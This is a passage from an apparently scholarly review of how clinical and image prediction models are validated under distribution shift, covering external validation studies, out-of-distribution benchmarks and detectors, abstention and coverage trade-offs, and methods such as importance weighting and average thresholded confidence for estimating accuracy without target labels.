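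Hundreds of hospitals used the model. *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU* (de Hond, Kant and colleagues, 2023) cites it as an example of wide adoption before external validation. Epic has since said that it would fit a new version to each hospital's patients. A good result at one hospital would therefore be evidence about that hospital's copy, and other hospitals would still have to test theirs.

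### How often researchers validate models externally

*Generalisability of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2023), a preprint that led to a 2025 journal article, reviewed 355 studies of models that predict when intensive-care patients will get worse. Only 39 (11%) included an external validation. In those that did, the AUC was on average 0.037 lower in the external data (95% interval 0.017 to 0.064), and 38.6% of the studies had a drop of more than 0.05. Two public American data sets, MIMIC and eICU, accounted for 79.5% of the validated studies, so this average may not apply to hospitals in other countries.

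Ghimire, Chari and colleagues (2026) found that external tests were still uncommon in neurosurgical AI, too. In *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties*, they reviewed 1,063 studies published since 2015. In 58% of these, researchers tested the model only on data from the same source as its training data or reported no validation. Just 4.8% combined external or temporal validation with prospective data, collected in a study planned before the outcomes occurred. Only two studies were devoted solely to validating an existing model.

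The average AUC was 0.86, both across all the studies and among those validated externally or temporally. These matching averages don't show that neurosurgical models perform equally well outside their training population, because they come from different sets of models with different tasks, and a disappointing external result may be less likely to reach a journal. Measuring the loss requires comparing each model's score in its training population with its score elsewhere, as Rockenschaub and colleagues did. Ghimire and colleagues also calculated that the AUC in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.94.

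### Reading a drop in performance

A model may score lower at a second hospital because the case mix is different, the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, or staff measure something differently. The lower score may also be due to chance.

Chance is the easiest explanation to check. When de Hond and colleagues tested a model from Amsterdam in Leiden, its AUC fell from 0.78 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.81) to 0.72 (0.67 to 0.76). The difference of 0.06 is a little more than twice its standard error of about 0.028, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The number of patients with the outcome matters more than the total number, as the 39 pneumonia images from Indiana show.

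To check for a different case mix, researchers can give more weight to the types of patients that were more common in the source. In the invented blood-test example, 20% of patients at the source hospital had a raised test, but only 4% did at the hospital with covariate shift. Counting each patient there with a raised test five times (20/4) and each patient with a normal test 0.83 times (80/96) gives the same mix of test results as the source. The table shows the effect of weighting for three kinds of change. At the source, the AUC was 0.83, and the average predicted risk and the death rate were both 10%. After weighting, the average predicted risk is 10% in every row.

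| Change at the second hospital | AUC | AUC after weighting | Death rate after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer patients with a raised test | 0.69 | 0.83 | 10% |
| Treatment that saves most patients with a raised test | 0.66 | 0.66 | 4% |
| Analyser that reports 100 of every 800 normal tests as raised | 0.79 | 0.79 | 7.5% |

Weighting removes the drop in performance only when a difference in case mix caused it. Telling whether a new treatment or a faulty analyser caused the drop still requires paired measurements, or at least a description of how each hospital took its measurements.

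The outcome can also be measured differently. In the pneumonia study, one program extracted the NIH's labels from written reports, another extracted Mount Sinai's, and people labelled the Indiana images by hand. In a check on 122 reports, the Mount Sinai program found 34 of the 41 that mentioned pneumonia and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 81. Some of the difference between hospitals may therefore come from the labels.

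### Scoring each patient's similarity to the training data

*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of check in a wider method. The first step is to identify where people will use the model. If only the hospitals that developed it will use it, the external data test its robustness, and patients unlike any at those hospitals matter less. If the external hospital will use it, all of that hospital's patients matter.

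The method then scores how closely each external patient resembles the development patients. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's record into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the record from them. An autoencoder trained on the development patients rebuilds similar records accurately and unusual ones badly, so the rebuilding error measures how unusual a patient is. Developers can give the trained autoencoder to other hospitals without sharing patient records.

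The team tried this on 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had received a new heart valve through a catheter. They left out each hospital in turn, fitted a model to predict death within 30 days using patients from the other four, and tested it on the omitted one. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival).

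The error was higher at hospitals 1, 3, 4 and 5 than in the internal test. When the researchers weighted the external patients to resemble the development patients, the gap shrank or disappeared at hospitals 1, 3 and 4. It remained larger at hospital 5, so the recorded differences between patients could not fully explain the higher error there. Ordinary external validation, without the weighting, would have shown only that the error was higher at all four hospitals.

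The model also did worse on the patients least like the development data. At hospital 4, the error rose gradually with dissimilarity and then jumped in the most unusual tenth of patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that the model tested there is still suitable for the hospitals that developed it, provided that it makes no prediction for patients whom a detector flags as very unusual.

Their choice of error measure, the Brier score, makes part of this hard to interpret. If a model correctly gives a group of patients a risk of p, its expected Brier score for them is p(1 − p), which is 0.02 at a risk of 2% and 0.09 at 10%. Unusual patients may be sicker, which would make their Brier score worse even if every predicted risk were right. Comparing predicted with observed deaths would help, but there are few deaths to compare. At the average rate, a tenth of the patients at hospital 5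 would include four or five.

The team acknowledges that the boundary between similar and dissimilar patients is also partly a choice. The autoencoder can compare patients only on recorded features.

### Uncertainty from the model and from the validation sample

The usual confidence interval for an external result treats the model as fixed and allows only for chance in the choice of validation patients. But chance also affected the model, because a different sample of development patients would have produced different coefficients. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, split the total variance of a performance score into these two parts:

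Var(Q̂) = Var_θ(E[Q̂ | θ]) + E_θ(Var[Q̂ | θ]).

Here Q̂ is the score in the validation sample and θ stands for the model's coefficients. The first term is the uncertainty due to the model. To estimate it, researchers draw thousands of sets of coefficients compatible with the development data, score each resulting model on the validation patients, and calculate the variance of the scores. The second term is the ordinary sampling variance, averaged over the same models.

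Their example model predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They developed it on 1,231 patients from one region of an international trial and validated it on 1,717 from another. Just under 100 patients died in each group.

| Measure | Estimate | Usual 95% interval | Interval with both sources | Share due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.046 | 0.038 to 0.054 | 0.037 to 0.055 | 12% |
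| AUC | 0.78 | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.84 | 36% |
| Calibration slope | 1.13 | 0.91 to 1.34 | 0.67 to 1.58 | 78% |

A larger validation sample would greatly reduce the uncertainty in the Brier score but would barely reduce it in the calibration slope, which needs more development data. Which interval to use depends on the decision. A hospital that will install this exact formula can use the usual interval. The wider interval is more relevant to a national committee that expects the developers to refit the model every few years and doesn't want to reverse its recommendation each time.

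Neither interval allows for differences in case mix, treatment or equipment at the next hospital.

### Recurring local validation

Youssef and colleagues argue that medicine should stop treating external validation as the final test of a model. Like Van Calster and colleagues, they hold that a good result in one place does not guarantee a good result in the next. They add that researchers often choose external data because it is available, and that a hospital with similar patients may still have different equipment and routines. Many models also use what they call operational inputs, which reflect how a hospital delivers care. They would question how a readmission model could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, where patients, treatment and record-keeping differ so much.

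They propose recurring local validation instead. Before using a model, a hospital tests it on its own past records. It then runs the model in "silent mode", storing the predictions without showing them to doctors, and compares them with patients' outcomes. The hospital can adjust the model to its own data at this stage. It repeats the tests for as long as it uses the model, since performance can also deteriorate within one hospital.

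The Leiden study supports their case. The model estimates the risk that a patient will die or return to intensive care within a week of leaving it, and it already had European certification as a medical device. Both hospitals are large Dutch university centres, and their patients were similar in age, sex and weight, but the AUC dropped to 0.72. It rose to 0.79 after the team retrained the model on Leiden data. Some of this improvement may come from new inputs, which were the patient's medical specialty and extra measurements of how ill the patient was.

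Recurring local validation is harder for a small hospital. Leiden's interval for the original model, 0.67 to 0.76, came from two years of admissions to a large intensive-care unit. With a quarter as many patients, the interval would be about twice as wide, from roughly 0.63 to 0.81, a range that includes both poor and good performance. Youssef and colleagues argue that a hospital with no data of its own would still need a pilot phase if it adopted a model that had worked in a similar population, and that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are. The similarity scores of Azizmalayeri and colleagues attempt to measure this for individual patients, but they too leave out differences in routines and equipment.

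A hospital can't test every model on the market, so someone also has to decide which ones are worth a local trial. Results from other sites are the best evidence for that choice, especially when there are many. Van Calster and colleagues count such results in a model's favour, whereas Youssef and colleagues suggest that external validation may not be necessary.

Shortcuts are a strong reason to keep external testing. A local test uses the hospital's own patients and machines, so a model that depends on a local peculiarity will pass every time until the peculiarity changes. The combined pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from its own two hospital systems, and testing on more images from those systems would have kept confirming that figure. Testing on images from Indiana exposed the problem, even though there were few of them and nobody planned to use the network there.

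## Out-of-distribution tests and detectors

The Indiana X-rays exposed a fault in the pneumonia network because they came from outside its two hospital systems. Machine-learning researchers call such data out-of-distribution and use the term for two tasks. One is testing whether a model still works on a labelled set of shifted data, which gives a single score for the whole set. The other is detecting individual inputs that look unfamiliar, so that the model can decline to answer or pass them to a person. A detector scores each input separately and needs no labels once deployed.

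Classifying out-of-distribution inputs accurately doesn't imply being able to detect them, or vice versa. For example, a network can classify foggy photographs as accurately as clear ones even if nothing in its output distinguishes fog from clear weather.

### How researchers build shifted test sets

The easiest way to build an out-of-distribution test is to damage existing images. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, applies 19 corruptions to ImageNet photographs, including fog, frost and random noise, each at five levels of severity. Researchers know exactly what changed, and the labels stay valid as long as the object is still recognizable. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level five because the damage often hides the object. It found that one kind of noise visibly reduced the accuracy of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, from level three, and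 another kind did so from level four.

Some current models handle corrupted images fairly well. *REOBench* (2025) tested Earth-observation models on such images. Models trained on images paired with text lost less than 10% of their performance in most cases, while some trained on images alone lost more. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) also describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain many examples of them.

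Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable result in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*. They measured how far everyday edits, such as JPEG compression or a change of brightness, move a model's embedding, the list of numbers it uses to represent an image. Six models from OpenAI and Meta were generally not robust to nine kinds of edit. An embedding can move without changing the final answer, which may explain part of the disagreement, but Liu and colleagues found that the edits also lowered accuracy on later tasks.

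A second method is to hold out whole groups or sites. WILDS (2021) collects ten data sets with shifts that occur in practice (*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, 2026). In one of them, Camelyon17, a model has to find tumours in images of breast-cancer tissue from a hospital absent from the training data, where staff may stain and photograph tissue differently. Miller, Taori and colleagues reported in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that among image classifiers of that time with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. TableShift (2023) applies the same method to tables of data, such as health and financial records.

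A held-out site makes a more realistic test than artificial fog, but a drop there is harder to explain.

The third method is to hold out a region of the input space. For example, chemists can group molecules by their core structure and keep entire families out of the training data. Suppose a collection has 500 families of 20 molecules. If a random tenth of the molecules goes into the test set, each test molecule will have about 17 members of its family in the training data, whereas if 50 whole families are held out, each will have none. The score on the held-out families is better evidence of how the model will perform on a new family, provided that the new family doesn't differ more from the training data than the held-out ones do.

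### Accuracy on the line

A shifted test set requires labels, which are often expensive. Labels would be less necessary if a model's accuracy on held-out source data predicted its accuracy on shifted data. Miller and colleagues examined this by plotting shifted accuracy against source accuracy for more than 3,000 models.

They first applied the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, to both accuracies. This is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The points then often lay close to a line,

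Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b.

For example, with a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy has 78% shifted accuracy, and one with 95% has 87%. An increase in ordinary accuracy from 70% to 75% raises shifted accuracy less, from 51% to 57%, so the relation would be a curve without the transform.

| Source | Shifted data | R² of the line | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
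| CIFAR-10 | A re-collected test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |

The study in the first row found the same pattern as the ImageNet re-collection, but across many more kinds of model. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

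A simple case shows how this could happen. Two classes form round clouds of points centred at μ and −μ, each with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(θᵀμ / σ‖θ‖), so its probit accuracy is the distance from a cloud's centre to the classifier's boundary, in standard deviations. The shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, and moves the centres in a random direction. With thousands of features, that direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the movement hardly affects the distance. Every classifier's probit accuracy is therefore multiplied by about α/γ, which puts all the classifiers roughly on one line.

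If the line relating ordinary accuracy to shifted accuracy held for a given shift, researchers could estimate it from some models and predict the shifted accuracy of others. They could also choose between models by ordinary accuracy alone. They would still need labelled data from the shifted distribution to estimate the line, a requirement that a related method, agreement-on-the-line, tries to remove.

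Earlier work supported the same conclusion. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested training methods designed for unfamiliar domains on seven data sets. Ordinary training, when done carefully, achieved state-of-the-art results on all seven. Many researchers concluded that shortcuts rarely do much harm in practice.

### Exceptions to the line

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On Camelyon17, the results did not follow a precise line. When they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, so that neighbouring pixels varied together as they do in photographs.

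Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where models with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer, with ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on data from the new hospital. In-distribution accuracy varied only slightly between versions, but the pattern became clear when the researchers added classifiers trained to use different features.

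Four of five other data sets also showed inverse relations, to differing extents. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed them because they compared too narrow a range of models. The inverse pattern disappeared when the team plotted only the versions with ten passes on one chart. Where the relation is inverse, a hospital that picks the model with the best ordinary accuracy will miss the one that works best for its own patients.

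Shortcuts can produce this reversal. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that separates cows from camels by whether the animal stands on grass or sand. Suppose, using invented numbers, that judging by the animal's shape is right 85% of the time everywhere, and that 95% of source photographs have the expected background. The table compares three models on two shifted test sets. Half the photographs in set A have the expected background, compared with 92% in set B.

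| Photographs judged by background | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on set A | Accuracy on set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Half | 90% | 67.5% | 88.5% |
| All | 95% | 50% | 92% |

On set A, the model with the highest ordinary accuracy has the lowest shifted accuracy. On set B, shifted accuracy rises with ordinary accuracy, even though the top model uses only the background.

Mislabelled training data can cause models with higher ordinary accuracy to have lower accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on an existing set of satellite images, built so that the region helped to predict the label. They corrupted the labels with a probability of 0.5. Among models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher ordinary accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. The relation was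 positive when the labels were clean, despite the regional shortcut. It was weaker but still positive when training on the corrupted labels stopped before the models had memorised them all.

They argue that a model memorises wrong labels by using features irrelevant to the task, and that these features change under the shift. In a simulation where some labels were wrong, adding training data raised accuracy on ordinary data but lowered it on shifted data, because a larger data set contains more errors to memorise.

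### Whether benchmarks test the right shifts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a shortcut, and show that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading data sets they examined still show a line, so these data sets, like set B, can't be used to distinguish a model that uses the shortcut from one that doesn't. This undermines researchers' earlier reading of the line as evidence that shortcuts do little harm.

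They suggest looking for events that break a correlation naturally, such as a pandemic. This is good advice for testing whether a model relies on shortcuts, but a benchmark with a clean line can still suit another purpose. For example, a wildlife project that wants to know how well a model works on new cameras should test it on new cameras, whether or not the plot shows a clean line. A missing line also doesn't prove that a test involves a shortcut, since random grain broke the line on CIFAR-10 too.

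An average score can also hide failures on a subgroup. Of 1,000 photographs from set B, 80 have the wrong background. The model that judges by shape gets 68 of these right and the one that judges by background gets none, yet the second model has the higher overall score. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such subgroups in standard benchmarks. They trained hundreds or thousands of models on each data set, then searched the shifted test data for subsets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower accuracy.

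Chest X-rays had the largest such subset as a share of the test data. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 over a selected 55,000 of them. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including diseases of the lining of the lungs. In a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the correlation reversed on only about 6% of the test images.

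A search for negative correlations can find one by luck, so the team checked each subset on models that were not used in the search. The subsets were not simply the hardest images, because the correlation was close to zero among the images that models most often got wrong. A correlation of −0.60 gives the direction of the relation but does not measure how many points of accuracy the better models lose.

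### Tests within the training range

Data from a new source can still resemble the training data. A molecule from a held-out family may have the same size, charge and chemical groups as thousands in the training data, so predicting its properties may require no extrapolation. In the terms used for patients, it is out-of-population but not out-of-distribution. A good score on such molecules is evidence that the model works on similar families, but weak evidence that it works on molecules unlike any in the training data. Teney and colleagues cite earlier work that similarly explained the line by the mild shifts in common benchmarks.

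Pretraining makes it harder to tell whether test images are new to a model, because most image models start from a network trained on a larger collection that may contain similar pictures. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalization requires an unseen test domain but does not address pretrained networks. Its published version recommends either training from scratch or pretraining without labels, and using several test domains.

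The effect of pretraining varies. In experiments by Miller and colleagues, networks pretrained on ImageNet fell on the same line as other networks for satellite images, but on a different line for wildlife camera images. The researchers suspected that ImageNet's wider range of camera angles helped with the wildlife images, but helped less with satellite images because those are always taken from above.

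Out-of-distribution tests are even harder to interpret for models trained on much of the web. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis with models that combine vision and language, without training them on the benchmarks. The relation was positive on the subsets where it had been negative for other models, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. The team warns against reading this as robustness. The benchmarks are public, so the models may already have been trained on both the ordinary and the shifted images. They may also have been trained on neither. In either case, the test would not compare familiar data with unfamiliar data.

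When a model's training data is too large for anyone to inspect fully, calling a test out-of-distribution is a guess. The score still measures performance on the test images, which may be all that a user with similar images needs, but it cannot support a claim about kinds of input absent from the training data.

### Detecting single unfamiliar inputs

The simplest detector uses the classifier's confidence. A classifier assigns a probability p(c|x) to each class c, and the confidence score is the largest of these probabilities. The detector flags an input whose score is below a threshold.

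A distance score instead uses the classifier's features h(x), the numbers it computes just before choosing a class. From the training data, researchers calculate the average features μ꜀ of each class and a shared covariance matrix Σ. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

D²(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ꜀),

and the detector flags inputs for which it is large. With one feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the nearest class average. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists about 20 scores, many of them variants of these two.

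Researchers evaluate a detector by mixing familiar inputs with inputs from another data set. One measure is the AUC, here the chance that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one. Another is FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs by one feature that averages 0 for cats and 4 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. It would treat four inputs as follows.

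| Input | Feature | Confidence | Distance D | Class given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 0 | 99.97% | 0 | Cat |
| Dog that looks rather like a cat | 2 | 50% | 2 | Either |
| Very unusual cat | −4 | Almost 100% | 4 | Cat |
| Aeroplane | 0 | 99.97% | 0 | Cat |

When a classifier is trained to tell cats from dogs, a confidence score can flag an ambiguous dog even though it belongs to the training population. A distance score can flag an unusual cat that the classifier labels correctly. Both scores can miss an aeroplane, because the classifier never had to learn a feature that separates aeroplanes from cats.

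Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that real networks fail in these ways. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance score to detect dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, confidence scores and related scores had an average FPR@95 of over 60%, so most unfamiliar images passed as familiar.

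To find the best result that any detector could get from a network's features, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples. A real detector doesn't have the unfamiliar ones to train on. Results improved slowly as networks got larger, and even the largest network left more than 5% error on difficult images.

Estimating how common each input is doesn't solve the problem either. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that flags improbable inputs treats −2 and 2 alike, though −2 almost certainly comes from the familiar group. Its AUC is 0.86, whereas flagging high values gives 0.92. But choosing the better rule requires knowing where the unfamiliar inputs will be.

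The best detector depends on what goes wrong. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a program lands a spacecraft. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. A detector that looks for rare states did best when a control was stuck, and a different one did best when the simulated physics changed, though with a trade-off in detection speed. This is only one small simulation, but choosing a detector for a real system is also difficult because people seldom know in advance which fault will occur.

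### Familiar inputs with a changed outcome

A detector that uses only inputs cannot detect a change in how those inputs relate to the outcome. At the invented hospital with concept shift, raised blood tests are as common as at the source hospital, so a detector flags the same share of patients at both, and its AUC for telling the hospitals apart is exactly 0.5. Yet the model predicts a 40% risk of death for patients whose true risk is 10%. Finding this error requires recording what happens to the patients, because a better detector or a larger training set would not reveal it.

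Flagging the unusual cat is the opposite failure, because it discards a correct answer. Li and colleagues argue that users often want a model to handle a noisy image, or one from a different hospital, rather than flag it. The two aims can conflict in training. Developers sometimes train a model to be unsure about a set of odd images so that it will flag other odd images. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, this improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on shifted images of familiar classes.

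### Refusing flagged cases

Coverage is the share of cases that a model answers. Abstention, or refusing flagged cases, lowers coverage in the hope of raising accuracy on the rest. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 cases are familiar and 100 are not, and that the detector has an FPR@95 of 60%, meaning that it accepts 60% of unfamiliar cases when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. It then flags 45 familiar cases and 40 unfamiliar ones, so coverage falls to 91.5%.

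| Accuracy on unfamiliar cases | Accuracy with no refusals | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.0% | 87.4% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

In the first row, refusing 85 cases raises accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. A detector that caught every unfamiliar case and refused the same share of familiar ones would raise accuracy to 90% and leave the model answering 85.5% of cases. In the second row, the model is as accurate on unfamiliar cases as on familiar ones, so refusing 85 cases doesn't improve accuracy and discards about nine correct answers for every ten cases refused.

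False alarms make up a larger share of the flags when unfamiliar cases are rare. If only ten cases in 1,000 are unfamiliar, the same detector flags about 50 familiar cases and four unfamiliar ones, and staff who check them may soon stop taking the flags seriously.

The accuracy of a model that can abstain means little without its coverage, the share of cases it answers, because a developer could raise accuracy by having the model refuse all but the easiest cases. Who is refused also matters. Azizmalayeri and colleagues recommended withholding predictions for the most unusual heart-valve patients, and if those patients come mainly from one group, that group loses most of the model's benefit.

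Coverage can also change from one site to another. Suppose a detector flags patients when one measurement is more than 1.96 standard deviations from the source average. If the values are normally distributed, it flags 5% of source patients. At a clinic whose machine reads one standard deviation too high, it would flag 17%, although the patients are no different. Whether refusing to predict for the flagged patients prevents mistakes depends on how accurately the model predicts from the higher readings, which the clinic can learn only by comparing predictions with outcomes.

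## Estimating accuracy when the new cases have no labels

A hospital deciding whether to adopt a model often has no outcomes to compare with the model's predictions, but it does have its own patients' records, and the developers may have labelled test cases from the source. Researchers have proposed many ways to estimate a model's accuracy on the target from these data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods that use the model's confidence, a measured difference between source and target, or the agreement between several models. All of them depend on an assumption about how source and target differ, and unlabelled records usually can't show whether the assumption is true.

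### What unlabelled data leave open

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* a limit on every method of estimating accuracy without target labels. Suppose researchers know the source distribution p_source(x, y) completely and know how common each input is in the target, p_target(x). They can determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if this knowledge and their assumptions about the shift leave just one possible p_target(y|x).

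One half of the proof is easy. If only one p_target(y|x) is possible, it gives the chance that the classifier is right on each input, and averaging these chances over p_target(x) gives the accuracy.

For the other half, suppose that two versions of p_target(y|x), A and B, both fit everything the researchers know but differ on some inputs. With two outcomes, 0 and 1, one can build a classifier that answers 0 wherever outcome 1 is more likely under A than under B, and 1 wherever outcome 1 is less likely under A. The classifier is wrong more often on these inputs if A is true, so its overall error is higher. The available data are the same in both cases, so no calculation from them can give the correct error for both.

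So no estimator works for every kind of shift. An invented screening test for an infection shows how much estimates can disagree. Its sensitivity, the share of infected people who test positive, is 0.9, and its specificity, the share of uninfected people who test negative, is 0.7. The model predicts infection whenever the test is positive. Half the people in the source data are infected, so 60% test positive and the model is right 80% of the time. In the new data, only 36% test positive.

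| Per 1,000 people | Positive tests | Infected, positive test | Negative tests | Infected, negative test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 600 | 450 | 400 | 50 | 80% |
| Target under covariate shift | 360 | 270 | 640 | 80 | 83% |
| Target under label shift | 360 | 90 | 640 | 10 | 72% |

Under covariate shift, a positive test still means a 75% chance of infection, and accuracy rises to 83%. Under label shift, sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, so 36% of tests can be positive only if prevalence is 10%, and accuracy falls to 72%. The test results are identical in both cases. Without any assumption, accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

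Label shift is the more natural guess here because the infection causes the test result, but the test results alone don't reveal that.

### Importance weighting

If the shift is covariate shift, researchers can estimate the target error by giving each labelled source case a weight:

R_target(f) = E_source[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)], where w(x) = p_target(x)/p_source(x).

In the infection example, a positive test gets a weight of 0.36/0.60, or 0.6, and a negative test gets 0.64/0.40, or 1.6. The 450 correct positive predictions then count as 270 and the 350 correct negative ones as 560, which gives 830 out of 1,000.

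With dozens of features, nobody knows p_source(x) or p_target(x). One solution is to train a second classifier to tell source cases from target cases. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) describes this in a related method. If the second classifier was trained on equal numbers of each and gives a case a probability q of coming from the target, the case's weight is q/(1 − q). When q is close to 1, small errors in q change the weight a lot. Raising q from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the weight, from 49 to 99.

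Importance weighting also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input in the target must occur in the source.

Even with overlap, unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because a few cases then determine most of it. The effective sample size approximates how many equally weighted cases would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Suppose 100 of 1,000 labelled source patients are old, but half the target patients are. Each old patient gets a weight of 5 and each younger one a weight of 0.56. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,778, or about 360. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error rises from 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points. If only ten of the source patients were old, the effective sample size would be about 40.

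One way to avoid extreme weights is to compare source and target only on the classifier's confidence, grouped into bins, instead of on every feature. In a small simulation by Garg and colleagues, this could in principle have recovered the accuracy exactly, but the result depended heavily on how they chose the bins.

### Label-shift correction

If the shift is label shift, the model's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same in source and target. The share r of target cases that the model calls positive then depends only on the prevalence π:

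r = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, so π = (r − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

For the infection test, π is (0.36 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 10%, and the accuracy is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.70, or 72%. Moreo traces this correction to a 2008 method called adjusted classify and count, which machine-learning researchers rediscovered in 2018 as black-box shift estimation. With more than two classes, a confusion matrix replaces the two rates. It shows how often the model assigns cases of each true class to each predicted class. Researchers estimate this matrix on labelled source data, then solve a set of linear equations for the class frequencies.

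The correction is unreliable when the model is weak. With the infection test, an error of one percentage point in r changes the estimated prevalence by 1.7 points. If the TPR were 0.6 and the FPR 0.5, the same error would change it by 10 points.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. If a test is positive for 90% of people with a condition and 30% of people without it, between 30% and 90% of people would test positive at any prevalence. If only 25% did in a large sample, the formula would give a prevalence of −8%, so something other than prevalence must have changed. Unlabelled data can't rule out covariate shift in this way, because any mix of inputs is compatible with an unchanged p(y|x) as long as source and target overlap.

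### Average thresholded confidence

A classifier's confidence is the largest probability it assigns to any class. The simplest accuracy estimate based on confidence is its average over the target cases, which equals the accuracy if the model is calibrated on those cases. For the infection test, a model calibrated on the source is 75% confident in each positive prediction and 87.5% confident in each negative one. Its average confidence on the target is 83%, which is correct under covariate shift but 11 points too high under label shift.

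Neural networks are often overconfident even on source data. The difference of confidences, or DoC, accounts for this by adding the change in average confidence to the source accuracy. If a model has a source accuracy of 80% and its average confidence falls from 90% on the source to 85% on the target, DoC estimates a target accuracy of 75%.

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which has four steps.

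1. Choose a score that tends to be higher when the model is right, such as its confidence.
2. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled source cases held out from training.
3. Find the threshold that makes the share of these cases scoring above it equal to the accuracy.
4. Estimate the target accuracy as the share of target cases that score above the same threshold.

Suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 source cases, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 800 of the 1,000. If its confidence is above 0.7 on 650 of 1,000 target cases, ATC estimates that its accuracy on the target cases is 65%.

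The threshold doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, the model might be wrong on 60 source cases above it and right on 60 below it, so the two kinds of mistake cancel out. ATC's estimate for the target is accurate if they cancel out there too, which nobody can check without labels.

The table gives each estimate's average error in percentage points. The researchers calibrated the networks on source data before making the estimates. They used ATC with a score based on all the class probabilities, not just the largest.

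| Target data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Cell images from new experiments | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 17 classes of living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| The same 17 classes, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
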